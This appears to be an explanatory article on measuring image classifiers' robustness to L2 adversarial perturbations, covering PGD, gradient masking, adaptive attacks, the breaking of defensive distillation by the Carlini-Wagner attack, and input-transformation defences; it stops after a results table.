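# Robustness of neural classifiers to L2 adversarial perturbations under adaptive attack

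## What an L2 attack is and how robustness to it is measured

A neural classifier is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that takes an input such as a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the input that makes the classifier return a wrong label. Researchers reported the effect in deep networks in 2013, when they altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice and accurate networks misclassified the results. Many defences were then proposed, and new attacks broke most of them soon after publication. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) attributes much of this to the difficulty of testing a defence properly. A sample of inputs is enough to estimate ordinary accuracy, but sampling is a poor way to find the worst input within the attacker's reach, which is what robustness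 depends on.

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L-infinity norm, the other common choice for images, is the largest absolute value of any entry. The two norms allow quite different perturbations, so a good result under one may be little evidence of robustness under the other.

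### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel in each colour channel. Most experiments use one of three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle at 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand categories, which networks usually receive at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

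From the entries the network computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, written z₁ to z_K for K classes, and the predicted label is the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the network did on an input whose true label is y. It equals −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network assigns to y. The loss is about 0.01 when p_y is 0.99, 0.69 when p_y is 0.5, and 4.6 when p_y is 0.01.

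Training differentiates this loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the same loss with respect to the input. This input gradient has one entry for each entry of the image and points in the direction in which a tiny change raises the loss fastest.

The length of the input gradient varies widely from one image to the next. Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, measured it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that it was tiny at clean inputs and far larger at L2 adversarial examples, which tend to lie close to the decision boundary. The softmax accounts for much of this difference. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct logit is p_y − 1, and with respect to any other logit it is that class's probability, so all of these derivatives shrink towards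 zero as the network becomes certain of the correct class. Steps proportional to the gradient would therefore be tiny at first and much larger later, so L2 attacks usually use only the gradient's direction.

### The L2 threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and allowed changes to the input. Under the L2 threat model, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input x with true label y. The perturbed input x + δ is an adversarial example if the classifier gives it a label other than y, the L2 norm ‖δ‖ is at most a budget ε, and every entry of x + δ lies between 0 and 1. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses targeted attacks on ImageNet because an untargeted attack can succeed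 through a minor error, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman.

Evaluations usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the architecture, the weights and exactly how the defence works. The attacker lacks only the outcomes of any random draws the defence makes at test time, but knows their distribution. Cryptographers follow the same principle when they publish an algorithm and protect only the key. Carlini and colleagues add that a legitimate secret must be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

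An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays within the claim's threat model. If a defence is claimed to be robust to L2 perturbations of length up to 1.5, a perturbation of length 2 does not refute the claim, and neither does one that meets an L-infinity limit but has an L2 length above 1.5.

Robustness within a small L2 ball is a precisely defined minimum requirement, because a classifier that fails there will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Real attackers need not stay within the ball. Euclidean length also does not capture what people see, as *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges, though the paper notes that image compression researchers rely on a closely related measure. Undefended networks fall far short of the requirement. Rony and colleagues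 show an ImageNet photograph of a curly-coated retriever that a standard network labels a microwave after a perturbation of L2 norm 0.7.

### Two forms of the attacker's problem

Attackers solve one of two optimisation problems. The first asks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

The second fixes the budget and asks for the highest loss within it:

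maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

An exact solution to the minimum-norm problem would show whether an adversarial perturbation exists at any budget ε, since one exists whenever the smallest is no longer than ε. This problem is also harder than the fixed-budget one. Rony and colleagues explain that both constraints in the fixed-budget problem concern only δ, so an attacker who steps outside the ball can shrink the perturbation to bring it back in. The minimum-norm problem has a constraint on the network's output, which no such simple correction can satisfy. The Carlini-Wagner attack, long the standard for L2, adds this constraint to the objective as a weighted penalty and searches for the weight. Rony and colleagues instead keep the perturbed input on a sphere around x, shrinking the sphere slightly whenever the current point is adversarial and enlarging it slightly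 whenever it is not.

In the fixed-budget problem, a higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. Suppose a ten-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.45 and one other class 0.55. The label is wrong, but the cross-entropy loss is only 0.8. If the true class instead gets 0.2 and the other nine share the rest equally, the loss is 1.6 and the label is still right. Partly for this reason, attackers often replace cross-entropy with the gap between the correct class's logit and the largest other logit.

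For a linear classifier no search is necessary. Take f(x) = w·x + b with two classes, one where f is positive and one where it is negative. The boundary is the set of points where f is zero, a flat surface at right angles to w. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ, and for a given length of δ that change is greatest when δ lies along w, where it equals ‖δ‖ ‖w‖. To bring the score to zero the attacker needs ‖δ‖ ‖w‖ = |f(x)|, so the distance to the boundary is

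|f(x)| / ‖w‖

and the perturbation that covers it is δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖². With w = (3, 4), b = −2 and x = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 3 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the boundary is 0.6 away. The perturbation is (−0.36, −0.48), which takes x to (0.24, 0.32), where the score is exactly zero. Any further movement in the same direction flips the label.

The formula also shows why deliberate perturbations are much more effective than random noise. A perturbation of length ε along w changes the score by ε‖w‖, while one of the same length in a random direction typically changes it by about ε‖w‖/√n, where n is the number of entries. Random noise therefore has to be about √n times longer to have the same effect, which is about 55 times longer on CIFAR-10 and 388 times longer at ImageNet size.

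A linear classifier with more than two classes has a boundary between the current class and each other class, and the attacker crosses the nearest one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended this to deep networks by treating the network as linear around the current point, moving to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeating until the label changed. Their attack typically needed fewer than three rounds. It is not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbation, because the method is greedy and the network's real boundary is curved.

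### Projected gradient descent in the L2 ball

The standard attack on the fixed-budget problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better name.) The attacker starts at δ = 0 or at a random point in the ball and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the input gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
2. Add a step of fixed length α along the normalised gradient: δ ← δ + α g/‖g‖.
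3. If ‖δ‖ now exceeds ε, rescale: δ ← ε δ/‖δ‖.
4. Clip every entry of x + δ to the range 0 to 1. Clipping never lengthens δ, because x itself lies within that range.

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) presents the L2 update alongside the L-infinity update, which follows the sign of the gradient and so moves every entry with a non-zero gradient by the same amount. The normalised L2 update moves an entry further the more that entry affects the loss.

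In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran an attack with 100 steps of length 2.5ε/100. With a budget ε of 0.5, each step is 0.0125 long, and the steps together could cover 1.25. The ball of allowed perturbations is 1.0 across, so the attack can reach its edge from any starting point and still move along it. A poor choice of the number of steps, their length or the number of random starts makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

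### What the budgets amount to

The usual L2 budgets are 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) compare attacks at these values in *Adversarial Frontiers*. The budget for MNIST is less standardized; Rony and colleagues used 1.5. If each of an input's n entries changes by c, the L2 norm of the perturbation is c√n, so dividing an L2 budget by √n gives the equivalent uniform change per entry.

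| Dataset | Entries (n) | √n | L2 budget | Same budget spread evenly, per entry | L2 norm if every entry changes by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 1.5 | 13.7/255 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet (224 × 224) | 150,528 | 388.0 | 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 12.2 |

The customary L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. A perturbation that uses all of it in every entry has an L2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. On ImageNet the customary L-infinity budget is 4/255, and the corresponding L2 norm is 6.1, about twice the L2 budget. L2 attackers are not necessarily weaker, because they can concentrate the change in a few entries. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could shift a single entry by half its range, or shift every entry in a patch of 4 by 4 colour pixels by about 18/255, well over the L-infinity limit.

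A robustness guarantee in one norm therefore implies only a weak guarantee in the other. On CIFAR-10, robustness to every L2 perturbation of length 0.5 implies robustness to L-infinity perturbations only up to 2.3/255. Robustness to every L-infinity perturbation of size 8/255 guarantees L2 robustness only up to a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03. Training against L-infinity attacks may well help against L2 attacks in practice, but the effect has to be measured.

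Units cause trouble as well. Some papers report root-mean-square distortion, which is the L2 norm divided by √n:

L2 norm = root-mean-square distortion × √n

Athalye and colleagues report root-mean-square distortion but call it L2. The actual L2 norm is larger by a factor of √n, where n is the number of entries in the image. A root-mean-square distortion of 0.005 is therefore an L2 norm of 0.28 on CIFAR-10, 55 times larger, and 1.9 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, 388 times larger. Counting pixels instead of entries, when each pixel has three colour channels, gives an L2 norm that is too small by a factor of 1.7. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a third unit, the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image, so the conversion to L2 depends on the image. A relative distortion of 0.02 is an L2 norm of 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 image whose entries have a root-mean-square value of 0.5,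 but 0.11 for a darker image with a value of 0.1. Some papers also scale pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, which multiplies every L2 norm by 255.

Rounding in these conversions can also go unnoticed. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) pairs an L-infinity budget of 3/255 with an L2 budget of 5 for images of 224 by 224 pixels, though the exact L2 figure is 4.56. This rounding is harmless for a rough match, but less so when comparing two defences a few points apart.

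Sensible perturbation budgets also have an upper limit. Carlini and colleagues report that on MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. When two images are that close, their midpoint is less than 4.5 from each, and a classifier can give it only one label. So for at least half of the digits, no classifier can be correct everywhere within 4.5 of both the digit and its nearest image with a different label.

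### Attacks bound robustness from above, proofs from below

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a given attack within the budget. An adversarial example proves that the network is not robust at that input, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, and a better attack can only lower it.

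Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that the network answers correctly under every perturbation within the budget. It is a lower bound on the share of inputs that are robust, because an input without a proof may still be safe. If the network still classifies 70% of the test inputs correctly under an attack and a proof covers 45%, the true robust share of those inputs is between 45% and 70%.

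For the linear classifier, the two bounds are equal. The attack reaches the boundary at a distance of |f(x)|/‖w‖, and the same calculation shows that no shorter perturbation can reach it. For deep networks, the bounds seldom match. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but note that a proof covers only the inputs it was run on, and that in 2019 most proof methods required networks designed to suit them.

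For each input, a minimum-norm attack returns an upper bound on the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. The robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs whose returned distance exceeds ε. Computing this share for every ε from zero upwards gives a curve that starts at clean accuracy and falls. Scionis and colleagues argue for reporting the whole curve because the curves for different defences cross. When they moved the L2 budget away from 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 17 of their 20 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking. A claim that one defence is more robust than another therefore applies only to a particular budget, unless the whole curve supports it.

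The gap between the upper bound and the true value is usually unknown. Scionis and colleagues compared L2 ensembles of minimum-norm attacks with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. On 12 of 13 defences not used to build the ensembles, the smallest ensemble came at least as close as AutoAttack to the lowest curve that any of the attacks in their pool could produce. They had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by interpolating between ten budgets, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, the comparison gives little reason to treat AutoAttack's L2 figures as exact.

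Using several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, provided the evaluator counts an input as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 40% of the inputs, with no overlap. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but combining them lowers it to 20%.

### Gradient masking

A gradient attack can fail on a classifier that isn't robust if the loss is flat around the input. For example, the loss along a line through the input might be 0.01 for all t ≤ 0.1, where t is the signed distance from the input, then rise to 5 at t = 0.15 and stay there. If the budget is 0.5, the adversarial example at t = 0.15 is within it. But the slope at t = 0 is zero, so an attack that starts there stays there no matter how many steps it runs.

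If the loss instead falls very slightly from left to right along the flat stretch, the gradient points left, away from the cliff. PGD then moves to t = −0.5 and finds no adversarial example there. This is gradient masking, in which a defence's gradients vanish or point in misleading directions, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

In one dimension, a random start would help the attack get out of the flat region, because four in ten starting points lie beyond t = 0.1. It would seldom help in an image, because a random perturbation of length 0.5 on CIFAR-10 typically extends about 0.009 along any chosen direction, so the attack would still start in the flat region.

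Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist L-infinity perturbations up to 0.3, then attacked it with L2 PGD, which could not find adversarial examples even at a budget of 4.5. This was implausible, because perturbations of that size can change which digit a person sees. An attack that uses only the network's decisions, not its gradients, showed that the network was far more brittle, though still more robust to L2 perturbations than one with standard training. They suspect that PGD failed because the first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, which flattened the loss. Elsewhere in the paper they conjecture, from evidence on L-infinity balls, that attackers who rely on gradients will not do much better than PGD. The MNIST result is consistent with that conjecture, which covers only gradient-based attacks and so gives little assurance when the gradients themselves are unreliable.

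Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design. A defence may contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, make random choices, so that the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next, or chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes on the backward pass. They examined nine defences from a 2018 conference, found obfuscated gradients in seven, and broke six of those completely and one partially. Their main techniques were BPDA, which substitutes a differentiable approximation on the backward pass, and EOT, which averages the gradient over random draws. Only two of the nine defences were tested under L2, so the count is better evidence of how common obfuscated gradients were than of L2 robustness.

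Several signs reveal gradient masking, though a defence can show none of them and still be weak. A one-step attack may succeed more often than an iterative one, or a gradient-free attack more often than a gradient-based one. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that PGD missed. The attack's success rate may stop rising as the budget grows. At a very large budget, every attack should succeed. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 27.7 is enough to turn any image uniform grey, so if a network still appears to classify better than chance at that budget, the attack's optimiser has failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

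### Adaptive attacks and the attacker's time

The remaining step is to test the defence against an adaptive attack. The attacker designs this attack after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and the evaluation needs a new one.

Running a well-known attack with its default settings does not count as an adaptive attack, however strong the attack, because its inventors tuned it on other networks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a process in which the attacker studies the defence for reasons it might fail, writes a loss function that gradient steps can increase, chooses a method for optimising it, and revises both after each attempt. The paper uses this process to defeat thirteen defences, all of which had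 already been tested with adaptive attacks by the researchers who proposed them. A defence paper's statement that it used adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness by itself. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard the attackers tried and whether their attack targets the part of the defence that is meant to provide the robustness.

Some defences mainly make attacks slow. Athalye and colleagues don't count this as robustness, because a network has an adversarial example whether finding it takes one second or ten. Carlini and colleagues add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. The time an attack takes also depends on the best algorithm found so far. In 2018 the Carlini-Wagner attack needed more than 35 hours for a thousand ImageNet images, while the attack by Rony and colleagues found smaller untargeted perturbations in under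 ten minutes.

The operator of a remote service can enforce a limit on queries, but that limit belongs to a threat model in which the attacker lacks the weights. In a white-box test, it makes sense to run the attack until it converges. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the earlier robust accuracy was too high.

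## Defensive distillation and the Carlini-Wagner attack

Defensive distillation retrains a classifier on the probabilities that an earlier copy of it produced. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* that the method stopped almost every attack they tried, with little loss of clean accuracy. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2016 that the attacks had failed largely because the network's gradients were rounded to zero. The L2 attack they built for that work became a standard test for later defences.

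### The four steps

Ordinary distillation compresses a network: a small one learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. Papernot and colleagues wanted resilience instead of compression, so they gave both networks the same architecture. They also used a softmax with a temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

At T = 1 this is the usual softmax, and a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. With two classes and logits of 10 and 0, the first class gets a probability of 0.99995 at T = 1 but only 0.525 at T = 100. The defence has four steps:

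1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at T, and keep its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at T.
4. Classify new images with the second network at temperature 1.

A soft label might give a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", where the ordinary label gives "7" a probability of 1. Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to produce a smoother classifier, one whose output changes slowly around each image. They also showed that the derivative of the softmax output with respect to the input contains a factor of 1/T, so for fixed logits a higher temperature makes the network less sensitive. Their intuition was that the weights would preserve this low sensitivity once the temperature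 returned to 1, though they said this needed further formal analysis.

### The original claim

The main test used JSMA, an attack that greedily picks a few entries of the image and changes each by a large amount. The budget was at most 112 changed entries (of 784 on MNIST), rather than a bound on the L2 norm. Papernot and colleagues took 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to get each image classified as each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.37 percentage points at any temperature. A follow-up by Papernot and McDaniel, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), reported that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method, a one-step L-infinity attack.

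Distillation at T = 100 shrank the gradients so much that their mean size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the network was smooth, and thought it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt to it.

### Why the gradients vanished

The 1/T argument assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. At temperature T the loss depends only on z/T, so to match a confident label the network has to make z/T as large as an ordinary network would make z. Its logits therefore grow by a factor of about T. Carlini and Wagner (2016) checked this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* by measuring the L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values). The mean was 5.8 for an undistilled network and 482 for one distilled at T =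 100. Step 4 then removes the division by T and feeds these larger logits straight into the softmax.

Suppose that in an ordinary network the correct class y leads a single rival r by 10, and the other classes are negligible. The input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = (1 − p_y)(∇z_r − ∇z_y)

and 1 − p_y is about 0.000045. That is small but harmless, because an L2 attack can rescale the gradient to any length it likes. In a network distilled at T = 100, the corresponding gap is 1,000. During training the softmax divides it by 100 and the probabilities look normal. At temperature 1, however, 1 − p_y is about 10⁻⁴³⁴, while the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer stores zero, and a zero gradient has no direction to follow. If the program computes p_y first and then subtracts it from 1, a gap of 18 is already enough, because p_y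 rounds to exactly 1.

The original paper contained a hint of this saturation. Papernot and colleagues measured a mean confidence of 81.06% on CIFAR-10 at T = 20, counting misclassified images as zero. The network's accuracy was 81.39%, so its confidence on correctly classified images averaged about 99.6%. They regarded the rise in confidence as a benefit.

Some attacks fail on distilled networks for reasons other than saturation. The version of JSMA that uses logits directly fails because it treats all logit changes as equally important. It will reject a pixel that raises the target class's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises a very unlikely class's logit by 15, and larger logits make such mistakes more common. The fast gradient sign method still failed when the attacker corrected for the size of the logits, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

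### Breaking the defence by rescaling

Dividing every logit by the same positive number does not change which one is largest, so the rescaled network gives every image the same label as the original. The two networks therefore have the same adversarial examples, and an attacker can compute gradients on whichever network has useful ones.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, a short paper that preceded their L2 attack, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified JSMA by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and simplifying the rule for choosing pixels. On MNIST at T = 100, the modified attack reached its target class for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, well inside the original limit of 112. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. The comparison slightly favours the undistilled network, since they had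 tuned the modified attack for distilled ones, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

The same problem can affect any network with large logits. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran L-infinity PGD with a budget of 0.031 on another group's CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack did little. When they divided the logits by a constant, the measured robust accuracy dropped sharply. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) also rescaled the logits and found subtler gradient masking in a different defence.

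### Deriving the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

The L2 attack leaves the softmax out altogether. It starts from the minimum-norm problem, with a chosen target class t as the required label. Carlini and Wagner replaced the constraint on the label with a function of the logits:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

With κ = 0, f is the amount by which the target's logit trails the largest other logit, and it stays at zero once the target has caught up. Adding it to the squared distance with a weight c gives a single quantity to minimise:

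‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The pixel limits remain. Clipping entries to the range 0 to 1 inside the objective can leave the search stuck, because an entry that has strayed past the limit has a derivative of zero and gradient descent gets no signal to bring it back. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote the perturbed image in terms of a new variable w, which can take any value:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every pixel value is valid for any w. The attack can therefore adjust w freely, using Adam, a variant of gradient descent that reached equally good solutions in far fewer steps than standard gradient descent.

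A linear example shows how c affects the search. Suppose the target class trails by 3 and the gap closes by 5 for each unit of distance in the best direction, so the boundary is 0.6 away. At distance d the objective is d² + c(3 − 5d) until the gap closes, and its minimum is at d = 2.5c. With c = 0.1 the search settles at 0.25, short of the boundary. The minimum reaches the boundary at c = 0.24 and stays there for any larger c. In real networks, a large c makes the first steps reduce f as fast as possible with little weight on distance, and the search ends further away than necessary. The attack therefore uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works, lowering c after each success and raising it after each failure.

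The attack requires a lot of computation. In their tests of different versions, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, counted 16,000 backward passes per image for the attack's default settings on an ImageNet network, against 37 for DeepFool. The extra computation produced shorter perturbations. On an undistilled CIFAR-10 network, the mean L2 norm was 0.17 for the easiest target class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. Later minimum-distance attacks are much faster. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient attacks and found that none was optimal in all cases.

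The parameter κ sets how confident the wrong answer must be. At κ = 0 the attack can stop at the decision boundary, whereas at κ = 20 its misclassification loss keeps falling until the target class's logit is 20 above the next highest. The higher setting produces a larger perturbation that is more likely to fool a second network the attacker has not examined.

### Why a loss on logits still works

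At the clean image, the correct class has the largest logit other than the target's. The gradient of f is therefore ∇z_y − ∇z_t, and descending it moves the image along ∇z_t − ∇z_y. In the two-class example above, the cross-entropy gradient also points along ∇z_t − ∇z_y when the rival is the target, but unlike the gradient of f, it is scaled by 1 − p_y, which rounds to zero.

The size of the logits still affects f, but the search for c compensates. If distillation multiplies every logit by 100, a value of c one hundredth as large gives the same objective, so in the linear example the threshold falls from 0.24 to 0.0024. An attack that uses the gap between logits without such a search is more sensitive to their scale. Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradients of this attack too, and they divide the gap by the difference between the largest and third-largest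 logits to remove the dependence on scale. On the L2 defences they tested, the choice between these losses made only a marginal difference.

Cross-entropy was a poor attack loss even without distillation. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on an ordinary MNIST network, and for random targets cross-entropy produced perturbations about a quarter longer than the logit gap did. Three losses built directly on the probabilities failed in about half of attempts, because their gradients are tiny near the clean image and grow by a factor of about half a million on the way to the adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end.

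### Distances with and without distillation

Carlini and Wagner applied the L2 attack with κ = 0 to networks distilled at T = 100, and it succeeded on every image. They set no limit on distance, however, so the 100% does not refer to any budget and is not directly comparable with the original 0.45%. The mean L2 norms are more informative:

| Dataset | Target class | Undistilled | Distilled, T = 100 | Increase |
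|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 25% |
| MNIST | Random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| MNIST | Hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | Easiest | 0.17 | 0.36 | 112% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hardest | 0.51 | 0.92 | 80% |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had "added almost no value". That is fair when measured against the original claim, because their separate attack, which minimizes the number of changed pixels, had to change only 19 on average for a random MNIST target, up from 16 without distillation and far below 112. But distillation did increase the L2 distances, nearly doubling them on CIFAR-10.

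These distances are upper bounds, so the rise could mean either that the decision boundary moved outwards or that the attack searched less efficiently on the distilled networks. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack helps to separate the two because it uses only predicted labels, not gradients. It starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves along the boundary towards the original. Converted to L2 norms, its median untargeted perturbation rose from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10, increases that gradient masking cannot explain. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) provides some further evidence, though under the L-infinity norm. For one type of target on an MNIST network, distillation raised the certified distance, which is a lower bound, from 0.018 to 0.027, while adversarial training, which trains the network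 on attacked images, raised it to 0.147. Distillation therefore probably did move the boundary outwards by a modest amount.

High temperature does not seem to explain the gain in mean L2 distance from distillation. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found essentially no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and mean L2 distance. In the original distillation experiments, however, JSMA's success rate had dropped from 91% at T = 1 to about 25% at T = 5. Raising T therefore made older attacks fail more often without making adversarial examples more distant. The gain may come from the soft labels or from ordinary variation between training runs. The temperature experiment did not cover CIFAR-10, where the gain was larger.

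The gain also matters little at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. The mean perturbation for the easiest target is 0.36, but this counts images the network already misclassifies as zero. Correcting for an accuracy of about 80% raises the mean to 0.45, so the perturbation for a typical image is still within the budget. On MNIST, distillation raises the mean for the easiest target from just below 1.5 to just above it, so the distilled network could look noticeably better at a budget of 1.5.

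### Transfer, and later versions

An attacker can also avoid the distilled network's gradients by using those of another network. Papernot, McDaniel and others had already done this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which used the term "gradient masking" for defences of this kind. They trained an undistilled substitute to copy the distilled network's labels, attacked the substitute, and fooled the distilled MNIST network at every temperature they tried. Carlini and Wagner also fooled a distilled network with adversarial examples made on an ordinary one, by raising κ. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at κ = 20, but reaching that rate from an ordinary network to a distilled one required κ = 40.

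Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a version that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout. The second network has an added "outlier" class, and its training labels assign more probability to that class where the first network was uncertain. They tested the defence only on MNIST, where clean accuracy was 97.28%, against 98.41% without it. The defence caught many perturbations with L2 norms below 4 from the two older attacks, but an attack modelled on Carlini and Wagner's still evaded it at some confidence settings.

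The apparent robustness from defensive distillation has since reappeared without distillation. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network at temperature 100, tested it at temperature 1, and reported a surprising gain in robustness. Under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 94.29% against 20 steps of PGD but 37.32% against a Carlini-Wagner attack, and they acknowledge that it does not resist targeted attacks. Saturation produces this pattern. The 37% is probably too high, because the same Carlini-Wagner attack left their ordinary network with 19% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to zero.

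## Input transformations and Defense-GAN

Defensive distillation ruined its network's gradients as a side effect of training. Two defences from 2018 relied more explicitly on steps that are hard to differentiate. Both alter the image before it reaches an ordinary classifier, and both were tested against L2 attacks in the papers that introduced them. One applies image processing to ImageNet photographs, and the other replaces an MNIST digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce.

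### Transforming ImageNet photographs

Adversarial perturbations are small and finely structured, so mild processing might destroy them and leave the photograph recognisable. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five transformations:

- Cropping and rescaling: take 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels, enlarge each to 224 by 224, and average the network's predictions.
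- Bit-depth reduction: round every entry to 3 bits, which leaves eight possible levels.
- JPEG compression, at quality 75 out of 100.
- Total variance minimisation: discard a random half of the pixels and rebuild the simplest image that fits the rest.
- Image quilting: replace each patch of 5 by 5 pixels with a similar one, usually drawn at random from the ten closest matches among a million patches of clean photographs.

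In total variance minimisation, "simplest" means having little variation between neighbouring pixels. The rebuilt image z minimises

‖m ⊙ (z − x)‖ + λ · TV(z)

where m is 1 at the kept pixels and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbours. The weight λ was 0.03.

Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be both non-differentiable and random. The attacker then has no gradient to follow through the transformation, and needs a perturbation that works on a distribution of altered images. They considered total variance minimisation and quilting the best of their five transformations because these two have both properties.

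In their hardest tests, the attacker had the weights of a ResNet-50 trained on transformed images, but attacked it without the transformation. The mean relative L2 distortion, which is the norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image, was 0.06. For a 224 by 224 image whose entries have a root-mean-square value of 0.5, the perturbation would have an L2 norm of 11.6, almost four times the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0.

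| Transformation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under DeepFool | Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | 65.4% | 44.9% | 41.1% |
| Total variance minimisation | 66.3% | 44.7% | 48.4% |
| Image quilting | 69.7% | 34.5% | 30.5% |

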